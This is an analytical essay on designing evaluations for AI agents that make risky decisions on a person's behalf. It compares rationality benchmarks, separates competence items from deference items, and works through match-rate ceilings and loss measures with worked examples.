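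The assumption matters only for some questions. One STEER question asks which job maximises expected salary, one paying $75,972 or one paying $69,183 with a 55.34% chance of a $15,882 bonus. The question states the goal, so it tests arithmetic, and the second job wins by about $2,000. Another question asks which investment to choose, a guaranteed $10,000 or a 50% chance of $25,000, and states no goal. The gamble is the right answer under linear utility, which values it at $12,500. But it is worth only $6,250 to a principal with square-root utility, who would be better off with the guaranteed $10,000.

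Most benchmarks of this kind take their correct answers from a theory of rationality. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) keeps the questions about the axioms and adds others about prices and markets. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also tests models on the four axioms, and *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models with idealised human rationality. None of these answer keys depends on what a particular principal wants.

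That makes the scores easy to misread. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite the best STEER score of 2024, about a third of the way from guessing to perfect, as evidence that models' economic rationality falls well short. This is fair for questions about games or profits, but an agent that gets the $10,000 question "wrong" might suit a cautious saver very well.

STEER lets users reward models for replicating human biases, but reversing the answer key doesn't test whether an agent agrees with its principal. An agent that fails the $30/$45 item may show the usual violation or the reverse, and either could differ from what the principal would do. STEER's section on decisions on behalf of others covers voting rules, auctions and the like, not choosing for one person.

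An evaluator can score an agent's measured risk profile by comparing it with the principal's own. Suppose the principal values a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 7.5 tokens, and the agent is risk-neutral. Across the 11 whole-number sure amounts from 5 to 15, the agent matches her on all but 8 and 9, where it gambles and she would take the sure amount. By her own valuation, she loses 0.5 tokens when the sure amount is 8 and 1.5 when it is 9.

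### The steps and where they come from

No study has compared whole designs for evaluating delegated agents. Several parts of the design below have published precedents, but the rest are inferences from the experiments and arguments about the standards.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Declare the standard, and whose utilities and beliefs it uses | Inference |
| Separate items that test competence from items that test deference | Partly Ellis and Huang, who separate easy questions from hard and Allais-type ones |
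| Reword the items | Mikaelson and colleagues, Raman and colleagues |
| Show the principal her conflicts and record her revised choices | Nielsen and Rehbeck (using the revisions to score an agent is an inference) |
| Work out how high a match rate could go | Inference |
| Report the scores side by side | Partly Raman and colleagues, who warn against relying on a single metric |

### Declare the standard

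An evaluator who chooses the standard after seeing the results can often find one that favours a particular agent. Raman and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their benchmark. Users decide how to score it, so there may be no correct way to compare two users' reports.

The evaluator of a pension agent might declare that the agent will be scored against what the client chooses after seeing where her choices conflict. The evaluator might also declare that probabilities come from the best estimate the agent's information supports, and that outcomes are changes in yearly retirement income. The evaluator should also fix one standard description of each option, since the client's choice may depend on how the options are described.

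The evaluator also needs to declare in advance whether the agent is scored on following the person's instructions or on making a choice the person would accept. In an example from Ellis and Huang, a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The agent followed the instruction but bought a ticket she would have rejected.

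### Separate competence from deference

Items that have the same right answer under every reasonable standard test whether the agent is competent. They include choices with a dominated option and calculations where the question states the goal. The 3,000/4,000 pair, the Allais choices and Ellsberg's urn test deference, because the right answer depends on the standard.

A score that combines competence and deference items can hide an agent's failure to defer. If 90 of 100 items test competence and the rest test deference, an agent that gets all 90 right and overrules its principal on the other ten still scores 90%. The evaluator should therefore report the two groups separately, and shouldn't interpret the deference score until the agent has passed the competence items.

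STEER helps diagnose failures by linking each complex skill to the simpler ones it requires, so an evaluator can check whether a model that fails to maximise expected utility also fails at transitivity. Mikaelson and colleagues similarly discard results that don't make sense as an attitude to risk, as when a model takes a small sure amount but turns down a larger one. In one experiment, tokens determined how much steering towards helpful behaviour an AI system would receive. The largest shift in that experiment, 4.12 tokens for Qwen3-8B, failed this check.

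The evaluator should also recalculate the answer key. STEER illustrates ambiguity aversion with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. It describes people as inconsistent if they bet on red over black and then on "not black" over "not red", but both choices fit a belief that fewer than 30 balls are black. The usual violation is to choose red over black and then "not red" over "not black".

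Deference items should include unfamiliar numbers, because the classic numbers produce far more of the textbook violations than most others, and models have probably seen them in training. Raman and colleagues generate fresh questions from templates partly for this reason. The items should also resemble the decisions the agent will make and have similar stakes.

### Reword the items

Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 37 versions of one gamble that kept the same information, for instance by replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times". Another 31 versions added a sentence that shouldn't matter, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer. Raman and colleagues had a language model rewrite questions for up to ten subject areas and five perspectives. They checked the new subject versions by hand because the rewriting sometimes changed the economics.

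The agent's choice should stay the same if the amounts, probabilities and purpose do. It may change if the purpose changes, since a principal may reasonably be more cautious with money for an operation than with money for a holiday. The evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand which changes should not affect the choice.

STEER reports a model's worst result across subject areas as well as its average. The worst result is particularly important for a delegated agent, because a seller can try, say, 20 wordings and use the one that works, even if the agent resists the other 19.

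An agent that always maximises the average payout will pass this test easily, whoever it is choosing for, so passing is not evidence that an agent serves its principal.

A principal won't answer dozens of versions of the same question, but she can answer two or three spread among other questions. If her choice changes with the wording, the evaluator should exclude that item from the match rate and report how many items were excluded for this reason.

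### Show the principal her conflicts

The principal should make her original choices before she sees any of the agent's. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones, so some of her choices should have real consequences where possible.

The evaluator then shows her each pair of conflicting choices with an explanation of the conflict, and lets her change either one, keep both or say that she can't decide. The explanation should include the case for keeping both choices as well as the case for the axiom, since the German experiment showed that a short argument can move people either way. Some people should answer again without an explanation, to show how many would have changed their answers anyway.

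The evaluator should keep both the person's original answers and her revised ones. The evaluator needs the original answers to score how well the agent agrees with what the person does unprompted, and the revised answers to score the agent by the reflective standard.

### How high can a match rate go?

Even a perfect agent can't match every choice of a principal who sometimes answers the same question differently. Suppose she picks her more likely option with probability q on every item, and her answers are independent. She will give the same answer twice with probability

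q² + (1 − q)².

If she repeats her own choice 75% of the time, she picks her more likely option with probability q = (1 + √0.5)/2 ≈ 0.854. An agent that always picks that option will therefore match about 85% of her choices, which is more often than she repeats them herself.

An agent that picked each option as often as the principal does would match only 75% of her choices. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that an agent acting on a user's preferences might do well to switch gradually between options, as people do, instead of at a sharp threshold. Scoring by match rate would penalise such an agent by ten points for resembling the principal more closely.

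The 85% figure holds only if her choices are equally noisy across items. If she always gives the same answer to half of the items and chooses at random on the rest, she still repeats herself 75% of the time, but no agent can expect to match more than 75% of her choices. For other mixtures, the maximum is between 75% and 85%. Repeating each item several times would show which items are noisy.

A person who remembers her earlier answers can repeat them, which makes the ceiling on an agent's agreement with her look higher than it is. If she would give the same answer only 68% of the time without remembering, the ceiling is 80% when all items are equally noisy. Repeated questions should therefore be far apart.

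Ellis and Huang used similar rather than identical questions in their two rounds, so we can't tell from their results how close the agents' match rates of 71% to 74% are to the ceiling. Chance also strongly affects scores on a short test. With 13 decisions and a ceiling of 85%, the best possible agent would match ten or fewer about 29% of the time.

### Include what mistakes cost

A match rate gives a mistake about a lunch order the same weight as a mistake about a pension. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) avoids this by measuring how far a model's reasoning falls short of the best achievable expected utility. It estimates utilities by sampling several answers from the model and evaluating each one repeatedly. Losses in certainty equivalents also reflect the size of a mistake, and they are easier to interpret because they are expressed in money.

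Either measure requires the evaluator to assume a utility function. An evaluator who doesn't know how cautious the principal is can report the loss for a range of functions. Suppose the agent turns down a sure 3,000 for an 80% chance of 4,000. The loss is zero with linear utility and 440 with square-root utility, so the result depends on the principal's attitude to risk. If the agent turns down the 3,000 for a 50% chance of 4,000, the loss is 1,000 with linear utility and 2,000 with square-root utility. The evaluator can call this choice a mistake for any principal who isn't risk-seeking, without knowing her exact attitude to risk.

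The report should also show the direction of the agent's mistakes. Hadfield and Koh point out that when AI agents shop for many people, independent mistakes that average to zero needn't distort prices in a large market, but a shared bias can. An agent that wrongly favours gambles for everyone is therefore more worrying than one with the same match rate that errs in both directions.

### Three agents and two principals

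Suppose Ana and Ruth both choose the sure 3,000 in one decision and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the next. After seeing that these choices conflict, Ana changes her first choice to the 80% chance of 4,000, and Ruth keeps both of her choices.

Ana's revised choices fit linear utility and rule out square-root utility, so the evaluator can use linear utility to measure her losses. No utility function fits Ruth's choices under expected utility theory, but Buchak's theory fits them with money as utility and the risk function r(p) = (p + p²)/2, so the evaluator can measure her losses with it.

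| Score | Expected-value maximiser | Risk-averse maximiser | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with original choices, either principal | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Match with Ana's revised choices | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Match with Ruth's revised choices | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Loss for Ana, linear utility | 0 | 250 | 200 |
| Loss for Ruth, Buchak's theory | 120 | 11.25 | 0 |

The copier ranks first for both women when it is scored against their original choices. When it is scored against their revised choices, it still ranks first for Ruth but falls behind the expected-value maximiser for Ana. The two maximisers have the same match rate for Ruth, but the risk-averse one loses her less than a tenth as much because its only mistake is on a close decision.

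Averaging scores across the two women would hide most of this. The expected-value maximiser and the copier would each match 75% of the revised choices, because each matches all of one woman's and half of the other's. A developer who saw only the average would have no reason to find out which kind of client she had.

The same arithmetic applies to a larger group of people who make the popular choices in this pair. The copier matches their revised choices at least as often as either maximiser does, unless more than half of the group revise in the same direction. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people changed their choices to fit independence in only about a third of the conflicts, in both directions combined. That favours copying over applying one utility function to everyone, though a maximiser could still do better when scored by losses if the people who revise have much more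 at stake.

### Which standard fits which decision?

Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that the rules for human representatives depend on the stakes, on whether the relationship is voluntary, and on the effects on outsiders. The rules for AI agents should probably depend on similar factors. The table extends their approach, and its last column shows which recommendations have a source.

| Condition | Standard it favours | Basis |
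|---|---|---|
| Only the principal bears the result | Her own choices | Clatterbuck and colleagues, for agents that represent their users |
| Other people bear some of the risk | Expected utility for an agreed goal, or her choices within limits | Thoma on the first, Clatterbuck and colleagues on the second |
| She can easily undo the choice | Her own choices | Inference |
| She can't undo it | Her revised choices | Inference |
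| She kept her choices after a fair explanation | Her own choices | Inference |
| She asked the agent to maximise a stated goal | Expected utility for that goal | Inference |
| Many people share the gains and losses | Expected utility, close to risk-neutral | Inference from Thoma's argument about large numbers |
| Nobody can ask her, and her answers contain known distortions | Corrected utility | Bleichrodt and colleagues |

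These conditions can conflict. A self-driving car's owner may have thought carefully about her attitude to risk and still have no right to impose it on pedestrians, so effects on other people should count for more than her endorsement. Having many clients doesn't by itself justify risk neutrality if each client keeps her own gains and losses.

Whether a choice can be undone determines who can correct the agent's mistakes. If the agent books a refundable flight with a layover, the traveller can cancel it. If the ticket is non-refundable, the agent should find out whether she would accept the layover before booking.

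Hadfield and Koh leave open when an agent should fill gaps in a person's preferences itself and when it should defer to the person. The loss scores suggest one way to decide. Suppose an agent's new client makes the popular choices, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to be like Ana or like Ruth. In the scaled-down question, both Ana and Ruth want the 20% chance of 4,000, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

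In the sure-thing question, taking the 3,000 would cost someone like Ana 200, and gambling would cost someone like Ruth 120. An agent that doesn't ask does best to gamble, for an expected loss of 60. Asking is worthwhile if the client's time and trouble are worth less than 60. If the prizes were 3 and 4, a question would be worth only 6 cents, and the agent should choose without asking. If they were 300,000 and 400,000, it would be worth 6,000, and an evaluator should mark down an agent that didn't ask.
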